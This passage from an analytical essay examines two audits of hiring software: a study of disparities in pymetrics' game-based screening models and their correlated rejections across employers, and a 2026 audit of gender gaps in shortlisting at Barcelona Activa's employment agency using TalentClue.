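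The researchers can isolate only one of these causes, pooling, because they calculated the pooled and separate rates from the same records. Bana told Smith, "There is no causal evidence in our paper." In another part of the study, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through nearly all of its models, which gave them complete results for 939 people and 495 models. Because every model scored the same people, differences between models could not have come from who applied. But a random sample of 939 would include only about 34 people who had said they were Black, too few for reliable rates. A much larger sample, scored the same way, could show how much of the gap came from the models and how much from the applicant pools.

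### Missing race data and unknown job performance

Race is missing for about 60% of the applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the positions with adverse impact, because they had to exclude positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated their race. They are probably right, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't.

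The data also come from one vendor that uses games, and from models already in use by the end of 2022, so the findings may not apply to software that reads résumés or to newer products. London is the most common city in the data, and many of the jobs were outside the United States, so the four-fifths rule had no legal force for them. The researchers did not see whom the employers hired. They treat "not recommended" as a rejection, which is reasonable for positions that received 2,404 applications on average, though some employers may have considered applicants who were not recommended.

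The most important gap for judging the objective is that the study has no measure of job performance. A low impact ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a specification error. Playing like the bank's chosen analysts might predict good analysis. The model would then be serving the bank's goal despite the disparity, and the dispute would be about whether the bank could reach that goal with less disparity. Playing like those analysts might equally predict nothing, including in the positions that passed.

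The study also can't show that the software made hiring less fair, because nobody knows how recruiters would have treated the same applicants without it. Stanford HAI nevertheless writes that such tools "increase racial bias".

### Rejection by several employers at once

When many employers use one vendor, an error in the vendor's objective can affect the same applicant at several firms. pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. In 42 cases, employers shared the same model, so an applicant's second application could get the same score as the first. Even separate models relied on largely the same games, so any flaw in the games would affect all of them.

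Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by the software from all four. If rejections were independent, each with the average probability of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, though only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this is about 21 people. Most applicants, 84%, applied only once.

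Bommasani and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found repeated rejections about as often as chance would predict. Bommasani's team takes the difference as a sign that a shared vendor produces a different kind of labour market. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists had designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even by unconnected employers. Without a measure of ability, nobody can tell how much of the excess comes from the shared software.

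Everyone in the sample of 939 would have been recommended by at least 52 of the 495 models. But the researchers estimate that people would have to apply to 25 positions like those they had already tried to bring their risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, ten applications would be enough.

### An employment agency in Barcelona

Researchers can also miss a disparity by checking the wrong stage of hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

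The agency uses a commercial recruitment platform, TalentClue, rather than training its own classifier. When an employer sends in a vacancy, an agency analyst turns it into filters and keywords for a TalentClue search. The platform returns a list of profiles using secret matching rules. The analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews people and decides whom to hire. Galdón-Clavell divides the process into seven stages and compares outcomes for different groups along the way.

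The final results look balanced. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which works out to an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference is not statistically significant. The shortlists look different:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
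| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Some of the disparity appeared earlier, when the agency matched candidates with vacancies. The jobs matched to women had a minimum salary €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men, and women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors. Shortlisting then widened the gap in several fields. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

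Candidates' preferences may contribute to the gap in full-time jobs. Galdón-Clavell argues that they can't explain it because analysts choose the matches, but candidates may state in their profiles what hours they want, and the data contain nothing about their skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell accepts elsewhere that the audit can't separate the effects of the candidate pool, TalentClue's filtering and the analysts' choices. The data also lack gender for 24% of records and include nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The absence of older people could be a fault in the data or a sign that the service excludes them.

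Comparing the overall shortlisting rates of men and women could have revealed some of the gender gap. In 2017 about 18% of all applicants were shortlisted, and the rate for men was 6.5 percentage points higher than for women, which implies a ratio of women's rate to men's of roughly 0.7. By 2022 the overall rate had fallen to about 9% and the gap to 1.3 points, for a ratio of nearly 0.87. The pymetrics checks did examine the right stage, but they combined too many jobs.

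Galdón-Clavell, whose organisation Eticas audits AI systems, recommends continuous monitoring in addition to occasional audits, which seems sensible given how much the gap changed in five years. An easier recommendation to follow is to record the analysts' search terms. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by age and sex, and the filters and keywords they choose are a large part of the system's objective. The agency keeps no record of these choices, so nobody can later compare what an employer asked for with what the analyst told the platform to find.
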